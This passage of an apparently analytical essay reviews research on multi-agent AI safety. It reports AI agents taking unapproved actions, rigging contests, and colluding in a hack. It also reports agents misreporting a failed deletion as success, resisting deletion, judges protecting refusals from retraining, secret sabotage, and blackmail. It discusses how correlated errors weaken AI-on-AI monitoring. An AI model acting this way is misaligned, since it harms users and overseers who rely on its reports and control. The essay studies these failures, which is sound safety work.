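The figure of 98% describes only how the episodes ended. In some of the Mythos 5 runs, one agent first won by force and gave way later, when a real company might already have lost a morning's work. In several others, the agents held a contest to see which language performed best. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. It won, and the losers gave up the jobs their users had assigned them. The instructions conflicted, so somebody had to lose, but the agents themselves designed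 the contest that decided who.

Newer models generally did better at ending conflicts and catching liars. This is good evidence that developers can reduce these failures, but not that more capable models will be safe together. Mythos models often locked the others out before making peace, and could do so faster than weaker models. When swarms of up to 80 agents built a game, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided clashes largely by rarely working on the same files, while the less able but more recent Sonnet 5 shared files and still got most of its changes accepted. Anthropic concludes that coordination doesn't arise naturally from greater intelligence or from aligning each agent.

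The trend is also weak evidence about collusion. Anthropic doesn't report which models formed cartels most readily, and the skills that help an agent negotiate a truce may also help it fix prices with competitors. All of the experiments used Claude models, so they can't show how agents from rival developers would treat one another.

### Why a correctable agent may stop waiting

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that a group can fail even when each agent meets a standard definition of corrigibility. A corrigible agent lets people correct it, block its actions or switch it off. This result doesn't depend on imperfect training, which could explain all the results above.

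The starting point is an older result about a single agent. Suppose an agent thinks an action is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 10 for the person it serves. If it acts at once, its expected gain is zero. If it first asks a person who judges well, the person will allow the action if it is good and block it if it is bad, so the expected gain is 5. An agent that is unsure what people want therefore has a reason to wait for approval. That reason is weaker if the agent is very confident or the person often makes mistakes.

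A second agent can change this calculation. In an earlier version of the paper, two nations each have an AI system that detects a threat to undersea cables. Each system can act immediately, wait for its government's approval, or switch itself off. The table gives the first system's payoffs, and the second system's mirror them.

| First system | Second system acts | Second system waits | Second system is off |
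|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Waits | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Switches off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the second system is off, the first gets 5 by waiting for approval and 4 by acting without it, so it counts as correctable when considered alone. If both systems are on and both wait, the governments can work together and each system gets 6. But if the second system is going to act, the first gets 3 by acting and only 2 by waiting. If each expects the other to act, both act and get 3. With these payoffs, a system does better on average by acting without approval if the chance that the other will act is more than two in three.

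The two nations are rivals, but the same thing can happen to agents that serve the same person. In the published version, two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same firm, and one manager can approve or stop both. Each agent expects its own campaign to make money and the other's to lose money. If an agent waits, the manager may run only the other campaign. The first agent therefore does slightly better by launching without approval, whether the second launches or waits. Once the first has launched, the second also does better by launching. By their own estimates, both would have been better off if both had waited.

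Agrawal and colleagues also prove that correctability does carry over if the value of both actions together is the sum of their separate values, as it might be for an agent that books flights and another that sorts photographs. Nothing the second agent does then changes the first agent's reasons for waiting. In the advertising example, the campaigns share a budget, so each affects what the other is worth.

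The proof shows that the failure is possible but doesn't show how common it is. In the model, the agents choose at the same time and can't communicate, and some of the differences in the advertising example are tiny (0.41 for launching against 0.39 for waiting). The failure also requires a fallible manager. If the agents knew every payoff and the manager always chose correctly, waiting would never be the worse option.

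### Agents among strangers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested six agents in a setting much closer to ordinary use. Four agents ran the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two ran Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual computer and could use email and a chat server. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

Some of the eleven case studies show the risks of letting an agent manage email. One agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number when a researcher asked for it directly, but disclosed it when he asked for the text of the email that contained it. In a third case, a researcher asked an agent to keep a secret and delete the message in which she had shared it. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it wiped its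 own email setup and reported success. The message was still in the mailbox, and the agent's owner had to reinstall the program.

These are mainly failures of one agent faced with a stranger, so they are limited evidence on whether safe agents make a safe group. In the few cases involving several agents, agents passed unsafe practices to one another, and one spread a damaging accusation among the rest. But when a researcher tried to obtain the agents' configuration files, the agents coordinated over the suspicious request and refused it. Shapira and colleagues wanted to find out which failures can happen, not how often they do, and they describe the software as an early version with many bugs.

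### Simulated societies

Emergence AI, a company that sells AI to businesses, has run the longest of these experiments. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes the first, in which agents ran for up to 15 days in five simulated worlds, with ten agents in each. In four worlds, all the agents used the same model, and the fifth mixed several models.

The worlds turned out very differently. According to Verdict, the Claude agents built a democracy with no recorded violence, while the Grok agents committed 183 crimes and were all dead within four days. The Gemini agents wrote an elaborate constitution and committed 111 arsons. DigiconAsia reports 352 crimes and seven deaths in the mixed world, where Claude agents began to steal and intimidate.

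The behaviour of the Claude agents is the most interesting result, because it suggests that a developer can't learn how its model will behave among other models by testing it only with its own copies. But with only one world of each kind, chance could explain much of this. A single early theft might change a small society in ways that wouldn't happen in a second run.

Emergence published a second round of the experiment in September 2026. It lasted 16 days and added staged shocks, including phishing attacks and disinformation. Wallstreetcn's report describes seven identical worlds, each with different agents, while *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026) reports eight simulations. In one scenario, agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. Agents also developed a language that observers found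 hard to follow, tried to hide what they were doing, and looked for ways to survive deletion when they thought people might end the experiment.

The false accusation fits Anthropic's finding that agents trust one another too easily. The other behaviour is harder to interpret, because agents in an obviously artificial world may behave like characters in a story, and models are trained on many stories in which machines resist deletion. A Google DeepMind experiment had a less gloomy result. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that when 100 agents worked on mathematics problems, some began to cheat and others began to counter the cheating.

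### Incidents outside the simulations

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, discusses three incidents in 2025 and 2026 in which agents did harm, or tried to, outside a simulation. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used a team of Claude agents for espionage. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In August, the UK's AISI reported that copies of Mythos 5 had coordinated during security tests, and that the model had pressed the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code.

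Anderson argues that safety often fails to carry over from individual agents to groups, and the attack on Hugging Face is his best evidence. The agents exchanged messages through a channel that OpenAI hadn't intended for messaging, and some reasoned that they should continue because their peers were continuing. They also used methods that other agents had found, so some may have done things they couldn't have done alone.

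He cautions that an agent would probably not have found the messages unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the group may have encouraged misbehaviour that had already begun. OpenAI had also turned off some monitoring for these tests and was using models less inclined to refuse hacking tasks. Defense One's *AI agents conspired to hack into networks and steal data* (2026) reports similar conditions in AISI's tests, where the institute allowed agents to disregard some security features. The incidents show that agents from two leading developers can cooperate in ways nobody asked for, but not how often agents would do so with all their safeguards in place.

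Unlike in the other cases, people directed the espionage campaign, but it is relevant because Anthropic's safeguards on individual agents didn't prevent harm by the team. Who should be held responsible for such incidents is a separate question from how they happened.

### Whether the models are to blame after all

Someone who holds position one can reply that these are all failures of individual models. A well-trained agent would refuse to join a cartel, and it would object to a predatory loan even if its job was only to forecast the revenue. Better training has helped, as the results with Opus 4.5 and Mythos 5 show. OpenAI believes that its agents deferred to one another partly because it had trained them to work under a coordinating agent, and a developer can change that training.

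Anderson mentions a case that supports this reply particularly well. In Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which AI agents run competing businesses, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic blamed training for business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. When it left this training out of Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

The reply is right that developers can make many of the repairs. But they have to find the faults first, and tests on one agent at a time will miss some of them, such as collusion, which takes at least two agents. Anthropic was trying to protect Claude from exploitation, which sounds like a safety improvement, and only a test with several agents revealed that Claude had started exploiting others. Such tests were still rare in August 2026. Apart from Vending-Bench Arena, Anderson found multi-agent evaluations in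 only one system card, the one for Anthropic's Opus 5, and he calls those basic.

The off-switch result is a bigger problem for the reply. A developer could train its agents to wait for approval whatever other agents did. In the undersea cable example, such an agent would get 2 instead of 3 whenever the other nation's system acted. A government might refuse to buy an agent with that weakness. If each government could verify that the other's system would wait, both could get 6, but neither developer can arrange that by improving its own model.

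Developers also can't run all the necessary tests alone. Anthropic can fill a simulated market with copies of Claude, and it can pay to use its rivals' public models. But it would need other companies' help to learn how Claude behaves among their unreleased agents.

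## Are the AIs independent enough to check one another?

Naam and Brin hope that AI systems can police one another. Even if the companies cooperate fully, this can work only if their systems make different mistakes. Systems that share data, training or suppliers are at risk of correlated failure, in which many fail in the same way at once.

Suppose two checkers each miss a fault with probability p. The probability that both miss it is

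p² + r·p(1 − p)

where r is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if one checker's miss makes the other's no more likely, and 1 if they always miss the same faults. With p = 0.1, two independent checkers both miss 1% of faults. With r = 0.6 they both miss 6.4%, and with r = 1 they both miss 10%, so the second checker is useless.

Accuracy matters as well as independence. Halving the correlation between two checkers' misses lowers the chance that both checkers miss the same error from 6.4% to 3.7%, while halving each checker's own miss rate lowers it from 6.4% to 3.1%.

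### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. In a dataset of 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, against 33% if the models had picked wrong options at random. In another dataset, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they matched 42% of the time, against about 13% by chance. The errors of 20 models that rated job applicants were also correlated.

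Models from the same company were more alike, but some models from different companies were also very similar. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A customer who bought the second model to check the first would have learned almost nothing from it.

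These percentages can't be used as r in the formula, because they leave out the questions where one model was right and could have corrected the other. Random guessing is also a low baseline, since a tempting wrong option can fool people and models alike.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Two independent models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions will agree on 82% of them by chance. If they agree on 91%, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same band. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were.

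Kim and colleagues also found that stronger models were more alike, even when they came from different companies. This counts against position three, because people will depend most on AI checkers when models become too capable for people to check. But both studies used models from early 2025 or earlier and mostly exam-style questions, so the trend may not hold for newer models or for spotting misconduct.

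Similarity can also bias a checker's verdict. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. For example, a Qwen model accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%).

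### How much a ninth checker adds

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By a standard formula, k judges with average correlation r are worth k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes, so the nine models were worth about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise the figure above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

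When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth four to six independent votes on the same questions. Some of the questions divided people, so a few of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings. But the panel of models was also worth only two independent votes on a different task, choosing the better of two chatbot answers.

Two other studies help rank these correlations. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) covers juries made of copies of one model. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. The last column of the table applies the formula to two checkers that each miss 10% of faults.

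| Pair of checkers | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 1.0% |
| Different families (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| Same family (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| Average pair on the panel of nine (Kohli) | 0.39 | 4.5% |
| Claude and Gemini (Kohli) | 0.60 | 6.4% |
| Copies of a MiniMax model (*When the Judge Changes*) | 0.66–0.71 | 7.0–7.4% |
| Copies of a Qwen3 model (*When the Judge Changes*) | 0.94–0.97 | 9.5–9.7% |

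Copies of the same model are the worst at checking one another. Models from different companies are better at it, but they are still far from independent.

The correlation between two developers' models also depends on the task, so no single number can describe how independent they are. Claude and Gemini were the most alike of Kohli's 36 pairs, and in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) their errors in forecasting events correlated at 0.74. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between them over 62 tasks, while a group of other models averaged 0.90 with one another.

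Gorbett and colleagues found that a lower correlation may not help much in practice. Pairing models from different families lowered the share of false claims that both accepted from 9.8% to 8.9% under one method of reading the models, but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% under another. Correlation accounted for only about half of these shared mistakes. The rest depended on how often each model was wrong, so a partner from another family is little help if it is less accurate.

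Studying checkers in pairs can also hide how often the whole group fails. Suppose three checkers each miss two of four faults. In one case, all three miss the first fault, and each also misses a different one of the other three. In another case, all three catch the first fault, and a different pair misses each of the others. Any two checkers share exactly one miss in both cases, but a fault gets past all three only in the first.

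*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that real models are closer to the first case. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. The excess is uncertain because 5.2% was only 17 problems. All the models also failed together more often on a set of science questions when the answer options were removed. Multiple-choice tests may therefore understate how often models fail together, since with enough models one may guess correctly.

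Chen's results also give some support for using a mixture of checkers. Among models of similar quality, a diverse group did better than repeated answers from one model. But combining models rarely beat the best single model, because it was hard to tell which model to believe when they disagreed.

That difficulty matters less for safety checks than for answering questions. In a majority vote, eight models that are wrong outvote one that is right, but a monitoring system can call in a person as soon as any model flags an action. This causes more false alarms. If ten independent checkers each wrongly flag 1% of harmless actions, people will have to review nearly 10% of those actions.

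### When everyone picks the same checker

Even when many different models are on sale, customers can create shared errors by all choosing the same one. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) analysed this "algorithmic monoculture" in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, using hiring as their example. If every employer ranks applicants with the same algorithm, an applicant it underrates is turned down everywhere. They proved that the employers' decisions can be worse overall than if each had used its own method, even when the shared algorithm is more accurate for each employer considered alone.

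The same thing could happen with safety checks. Suppose ten companies each need a checker for their agents (the numbers are invented). The best checker on the market misses 8% of faults, and ten others each miss 10%, independently. If every company buys the best one, the same 8% of faults get past all ten companies. If each company instead buys a different one of the other ten, each misses 10%, but almost no faults get past all of them. However, a company benefits from this variety only if the others tell it what they find, and otherwise it is better off with the most accurate checker.

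Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the firms had picked applicants at random. Part of that gap is harmless, because all the firms were advertising the same job and some applicants were presumably unsuited to it.

Some researchers think the worry about monoculture is exaggerated. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the harm in one kind of hiring market and concludes that the risk there doesn't seem grave. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that one shared system can combine many models, and finds that such a system slightly outperforms firms that each use a different model. These are good replies about average decision quality, but they are less reassuring about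 a rare fault that everyone misses. A single shared system would also give an attacker a single target.

Companies can also share a weakness without realising it if they buy from different sellers whose products use the same underlying model. The register of agents proposed in position four would show this only if it recorded each agent's owner, the model the agent runs on, and what that model was built from.

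### A thousand agents, one opinion

Checkers that begin with independent opinions may lose that independence by watching one another. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, August 2026) reported on an experiment that *Science Advances* had just published. An earlier version of the study is *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024).

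Each agent started with one of two meaningless options. One at a time, agents saw a list of everyone else's current choice and chose again. They had no memory of earlier rounds and no instruction to agree, and every agent in a group ran the same model. For nearly all the models, the chance of choosing the first option fitted the formula

P = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

where m is the first option's share of the group minus the second's, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the crowd.

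If 60% of the group favours the first option, m is 0.2. With β = 2, the next agent chooses that option 69% of the time, so the majority tends to grow. With β = 0.5, the agent chooses it 55% of the time, so the majority tends to shrink. The dividing line between the two is β = 1, but a large group needs a higher β to agree completely, about 3.5 for 1,000 agents.

For most models β fell as the group grew, so groups could agree only up to a certain size, which was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000, the largest size tested. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes these limits to how well a model can detect a narrow majority in a long list. If so, newer models that read long lists better may conform in larger groups.

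Following the majority does no harm when neither option is better, so this experiment alone is weak evidence about whether AIs can check one another. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes two more relevant follow-up studies by members of the same team. In one, models compared the lengths of lines perfectly when alone, but began to give wrong answers when told that other participants had chosen them. In the other, groups of 50 agents sometimes settled on positions that went against their training. A few stubborn agents could push a group into such a position, and the group stayed there after the researchers removed those agents.

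A partial remedy is to record each checker's first verdict before it sees the others' verdicts, much as police interview witnesses separately. The checkers should then discuss the case so that they can still pool what they know.

### Where a rival saw more

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The models had different weaknesses. Claude was best at following its developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them, but it was worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training. On difficult factual questions, Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made more things up.

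In Anthropic's tests, o3 was the most robust of the OpenAI models and the other three were more likely to help with misuse, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). But every model from both companies at least sometimes tried to blackmail its simulated operator, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests Reveal Their AI Models Helped Plan*.

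OpenAI valued some of Anthropic's scenarios, such as those on whistleblowing, because they went beyond the areas OpenAI usually tests. It also warned that the comparisons were uneven, partly because people had developed some of OpenAI's tests by attacking its own models. The exercise is good evidence that rival companies can learn from testing each other's models, but weaker evidence that their AIs can check each other, because each company's staff chose the tests.

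Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, provide a more direct example. They gave AI judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether the model had followed its operator's instructions. The correct answer was always no, but they also told the judges that a "no" would help train such refusals out of future models. Five Claude models gave the wrong answer in 62 to 86% of calls, and their written reasoning often mentioned protecting the refusals. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 were wrong in only 1 to 14% of calls.

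Two checkers can't both be wrong more often than the more accurate one is wrong. Claude Mythos Preview was wrong 86% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1%, so they could both be wrong at most 1% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 was wrong 74% of the time. Its error rate and Mythos Preview's add up to 160%, which is 60 points over 100%, so those two would both be wrong at least 60% of the time.

Gemini alone would have done as well as the mixed pair here, but nobody could have been sure of that beforehand, so there is good reason to use several companies' models. Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about AI welfare and mass surveillance, subjects on which Claude models often take a moral stand. Other companies' models may have different biases that other transcripts would reveal.

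In 11 of 20 runs of another scenario, Gemini secretly interfered with a research project it had objected to. Kimi did something similar once, and ten other models never did. Models also differ in less extreme situations. Anthropic describes a study that tested models from four companies on more than 300,000 scenarios in which two principles conflict, and the models often responded very differently. These differences make it less likely that every company's AI will misbehave at the same time. But a model that behaves well may still fail to notice when another misbehaves.

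### Measuring what they all miss

The studies of correlation mostly use exam-style questions, while the studies of harmful behaviour mostly count how often each model misbehaves. To settle whether AIs can check one another, researchers need to measure how correlated different developers' models are when the models look for harmful behaviour.

They could collect records of agents at work, have people confirm which records contain something harmful, and show the records separately to a checker from each major developer. They would report each checker's miss rate and false alarms, the correlation between each pair's misses, and the share of harmful cases that every checker missed. With 1,000 harmful cases and checkers that each miss 10%, an independent pair would both miss about 10 cases, and a pair with a correlation of 0.6 would both miss about 64. Cases that every checker misses are rarer,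 so estimating their rate takes a larger sample. Chen's 17 problems, for example, are consistent with a true rate from 3% to 8%.

Researchers would have to repeat the test with new cases for each generation of models, because the most important question is whether the correlation rises as models become more capable. They should also include the companies' internal models, which may most need checking. By the formula Kohli used, ten checkers with an average correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about five independent ones. At 0.6 they are equivalent to fewer than two, and adding another company's AI would barely make the group safer.

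## Do defenders keep up when capability spreads?

When one AI detects an attack by another, someone still has to stop it. Positions two and three both accept that dangerous capabilities will spread, and expect people to protect themselves using the same capabilities. This works only if better AI helps defenders at least as much as it helps attackers.

Scholars of international relations call this the offence-defence balance. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) quotes a standard definition, the "relative ease of carrying out and defending against attacks". *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people also use the term for how much damage attacks do. It argues that asking which side the balance favours is probably not very useful, because the goal is to help defenders either way. But the answer affects how much anyone should rely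 on resilience. The case for restricting a capability is stronger when attackers gain more from it than defenders do.

### When both sides try harder

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked what happens when both sides in a conflict invest more. In their simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, extra investment favours attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high. For example, a small army can't guard all of a long border, so an invader can gather its troops at a gap, but a large enough army can cover the whole border.

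In a cyberattack, the gap is a flaw that the attacker has found and the defender hasn't. A simplified version of the model shows how this works. Suppose a program has n flaws, each side finds any given flaw with probability q, and the defender fixes whatever it finds. The attacker can then use a given flaw with probability q(1 − q), and the chance that it has at least one usable flaw is

1 − (1 − q(1 − q))ⁿ

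Suppose there are ten flaws, and the attacker and defender each have an independent chance q of finding any given one. When q is 1%, the attacker has a 9.5% chance of finding a flaw the defender missed, because it finds almost nothing. That chance peaks at 94.4% when q is 50%, then falls back to 9.5% when q is 99%, because the defender has nearly always found the same flaws. More searching by both sides therefore helps the defender only once q passes 50%.

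Getting past that point can take a lot of work. If each week of searching has a 1% chance of finding a given flaw, the chance of having found it reaches 50% after 69 weeks and 99% after 458. AI could greatly shorten those times, but both sides would still have to pass through the dangerous middle range of probabilities.

The calculation assumes that both sides search equally well, that nobody adds new flaws, and that the defender repairs every flaw it finds at once. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which concerns organisations that lag behind in security, stresses that companies also have to invest in defence, because a company that spends nothing will lose to an attacker who spends something.

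The assumption about repairs matters most. If a fix reaches a particular system in time with probability s, the attacker can use a given flaw with probability q(1 − sq). The table shows the attacker's chance of being able to use at least one of ten flaws.

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Every fix arrives in time | 90% arrive in time | 50% arrive in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
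| 50% | 94.4% | 96.0% | 99.1% |
| 90% | 61.1% | 84.7% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 9.5% | 68.1% | 99.9% |

If only half the fixes arrive in time, the attacker's chance of success never comes back down, and better search tools for both sides help only the attacker. Even if 90% arrive in time, the defender loses most of its advantage. An organisation's safety therefore depends at least as much on how quickly it installs fixes as on how quickly anyone finds the flaws.

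### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair important software before attackers had equally capable AI. This was an attempt to use what Toner calls an adaptation buffer. Field's *A new Anthropic model found security problems* names Nvidia, Google, Amazon Web Services and Apple among the early partners. The Cloud Security Alliance says that twelve major technology partners took part at the start and that about 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries, joined later.

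Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Anthropic wrote that progress used to depend on how fast people could find flaws and now depends on how fast they can verify, disclose and patch them.

This backlog was large in open-source software. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 findings to the maintainers of 281 projects, and that only 97, or about 6%, had a confirmed patch. The alliance also gives a figure of less than 1%, but this unfairly compares the 97 patches with all 10,000 findings, which include flaws in the partners' own products, without counting the partners' repairs. The programme was less than two months old, but some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. They were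 also dealing with a flood of poor bug reports written by AI.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was withholding the details. He also denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, keeping Mythos private gave defenders less of a head start than Anthropic hoped.

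The security company VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of findings after five months. Anthropic had updated it only twice, in bulk, and its dates didn't show when each finding had become public. VulnCheck found many discrepancies but also concluded that AI tools are extremely useful for discovering flaws. Glasswing is therefore strong evidence that AI can find flaws in large numbers, but much weaker evidence that it has made the world's software safer.

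The head start may also have been short. Barry estimates that open-weight models are six to seven months behind on cybersecurity. If that lag held, open-weight models would have matched Mythos Preview by about October or November, and anyone with the hardware could then have used them to look for flaws that maintainers hadn't yet fixed.

### The PHP emergency

Defenders faced a harder test in October 2026 with two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

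According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the security company Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, and another company, Wiz, independently found the same flaw. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that researchers using AI took two weeks to turn a two-year-old bug that had stumped human developers into working exploits, which are methods or programs that take advantage of a flaw. OpenAI then spent two months leading a coalition to prepare a response. PHP's maintainers led the work on the fixes, and companies such as Cloudflare helped prepare protections.

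The coalition planned to release everything on 21 October, but the information leaked early. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects reports from the following weeks. On 17 October, somebody tried to exploit the flaws on one of Amazon's honeypots, which are decoy servers that record attacks. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of the flaws. On the 21st, Amazon saw exploit code from about 02:00 UTC, twelve hours before the fixes were due. Some website owners turned off file uploads as a stopgap, and others took their sites offline. Gina Peter Banyard, one of PHP's core developers, warned that only an update would solve the problem.

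A leak is hard to avoid when so many people need to prepare. To use invented numbers, if 200 people know a secret and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is 63%. After the release, OpenAI proposed a five-stage plan for handling flaws found by AI, under which a project's maintainers would decide who learns of a flaw first (Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*). *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* relays an argument from the legal scholar Peter Swire that secrecy helps software less than it helps an army, because software flaws are hard to hide and publicity prompts programmers to fix them. That argument supports keeping the secret only briefly, but it doesn't support publishing before a fix exists.

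The maintainers released fixes for four versions of PHP on schedule. The web host DreamHost soon reported that it had applied them across its whole network, so its customers didn't need to do anything. But *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) pointed out that many servers were running outdated versions. Owners whose version had no official fix first had to upgrade, which can break an old website.

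SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by 26 October a laboratory in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries. A researcher at Perplexity recorded 35 successful break-ins on his own honeypots, though he had set them up to make the attack easy. By the evening of 28 October, GreyNoise had counted 209,276 attempts on its sensors and confirmed only two successes, according to its *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026*. A day later, it had counted at least six successes.

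Part of the reason is technical. The computer scientist Steve Bagley explained that the attack has to hit the same "slot" on a server several times. This works on a quiet test machine, but on a busy website other visitors' requests keep changing the order. Servers also differ, so attackers usually have to adapt the exploit to each kind.

One group did adapt it. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Dream attributes to a Chinese group. The attackers used a search engine for internet-connected devices to find about 19,000 firewalls, and narrowed these to 240 that suited their exploit. They broke into 24, mostly on 23 and 24 October, and combined the PHP flaws with a flaw in Linux to take full control. On 22 of them, the attackers only left a way to return later. The other two appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated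 with the US government, and the attackers went further with these, probably gaining lasting access to the organisation's internal network. Dream found signs that the attackers had used Claude Code, DeepSeek and Kimi.

These attackers therefore broke into one in ten of the firewalls on their list, while the attackers GreyNoise recorded almost always failed. Differences between servers protected most of the web, but that protection may weaken as AI makes it easier to write a separate exploit for each kind of server. Trail of Bits, another security company, says it already has an unreleased exploit that works on standard configurations.

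The absence of reported mass attacks also calls for some caution. SC Media UK wrote on 26 October that nobody had publicly reported a successful exploitation, but by then the attackers had been inside the firewalls for two or three days. Some early reports claimed too much. Palo Alto Networks withdrew a statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency because it couldn't confirm the connection. By 3 December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the industry had overreacted, which suggests that attackers had not taken over much of the web.

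Defenders came out ahead overall. They found the flaws first, had fixes ready, and limited the known damage to a small number of systems. But they were also lucky that the exploit was unreliable. If it had been reliable, attackers could have done disastrous damage in the four days between the first known attempt and the fixes.

### Proving that a flaw isn't there

Defenders can use formal verification to prove that a program has no flaws of a certain kind, and attackers have no equivalent. A person or an AI writes a mathematical proof about the program, and a simple, trusted piece of software checks every step. The work used to be extremely slow. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

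On 22 October 2026, the day after the PHP release, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are code that other programs reuse. For some libraries, Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* gives the example of a library for RISC-V chips. The proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

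In the simplified model, verification reduces n, the number of flaws. If each side finds any given flaw half the time, cutting n from ten to one lowers the attacker's chance of finding a flaw the defender missed from 94.4% to 25%. A cheap or even dishonest model could safely write the proof, because nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it, as long as people had stated the right property to prove.

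Choosing which property to prove is the difficult part, because a proof that a program never makes a memory error doesn't show that it checks passwords properly. The RISC-V result also doesn't cover larger inputs or programs that do several things at once, where bugs often go unnoticed. A verified library protects only the people who install it, so a website still running the old version is no safer. This work is the most promising evidence that AI can favour defenders in software, but 123 libraries are a small part of the software people depend on.

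### Defences that somebody has to manufacture

Vaccines are slower to deploy than software fixes like the PHP fix, which DreamHost could copy to every server on its network at almost no cost. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but mass vaccination in Britain and the United States didn't begin until December, after months of trials and manufacturing. If AI had designed the vaccine in an hour, people would have received it only a few days sooner. If cases double every week, they grow about 1,000-fold during a ten-week delay.

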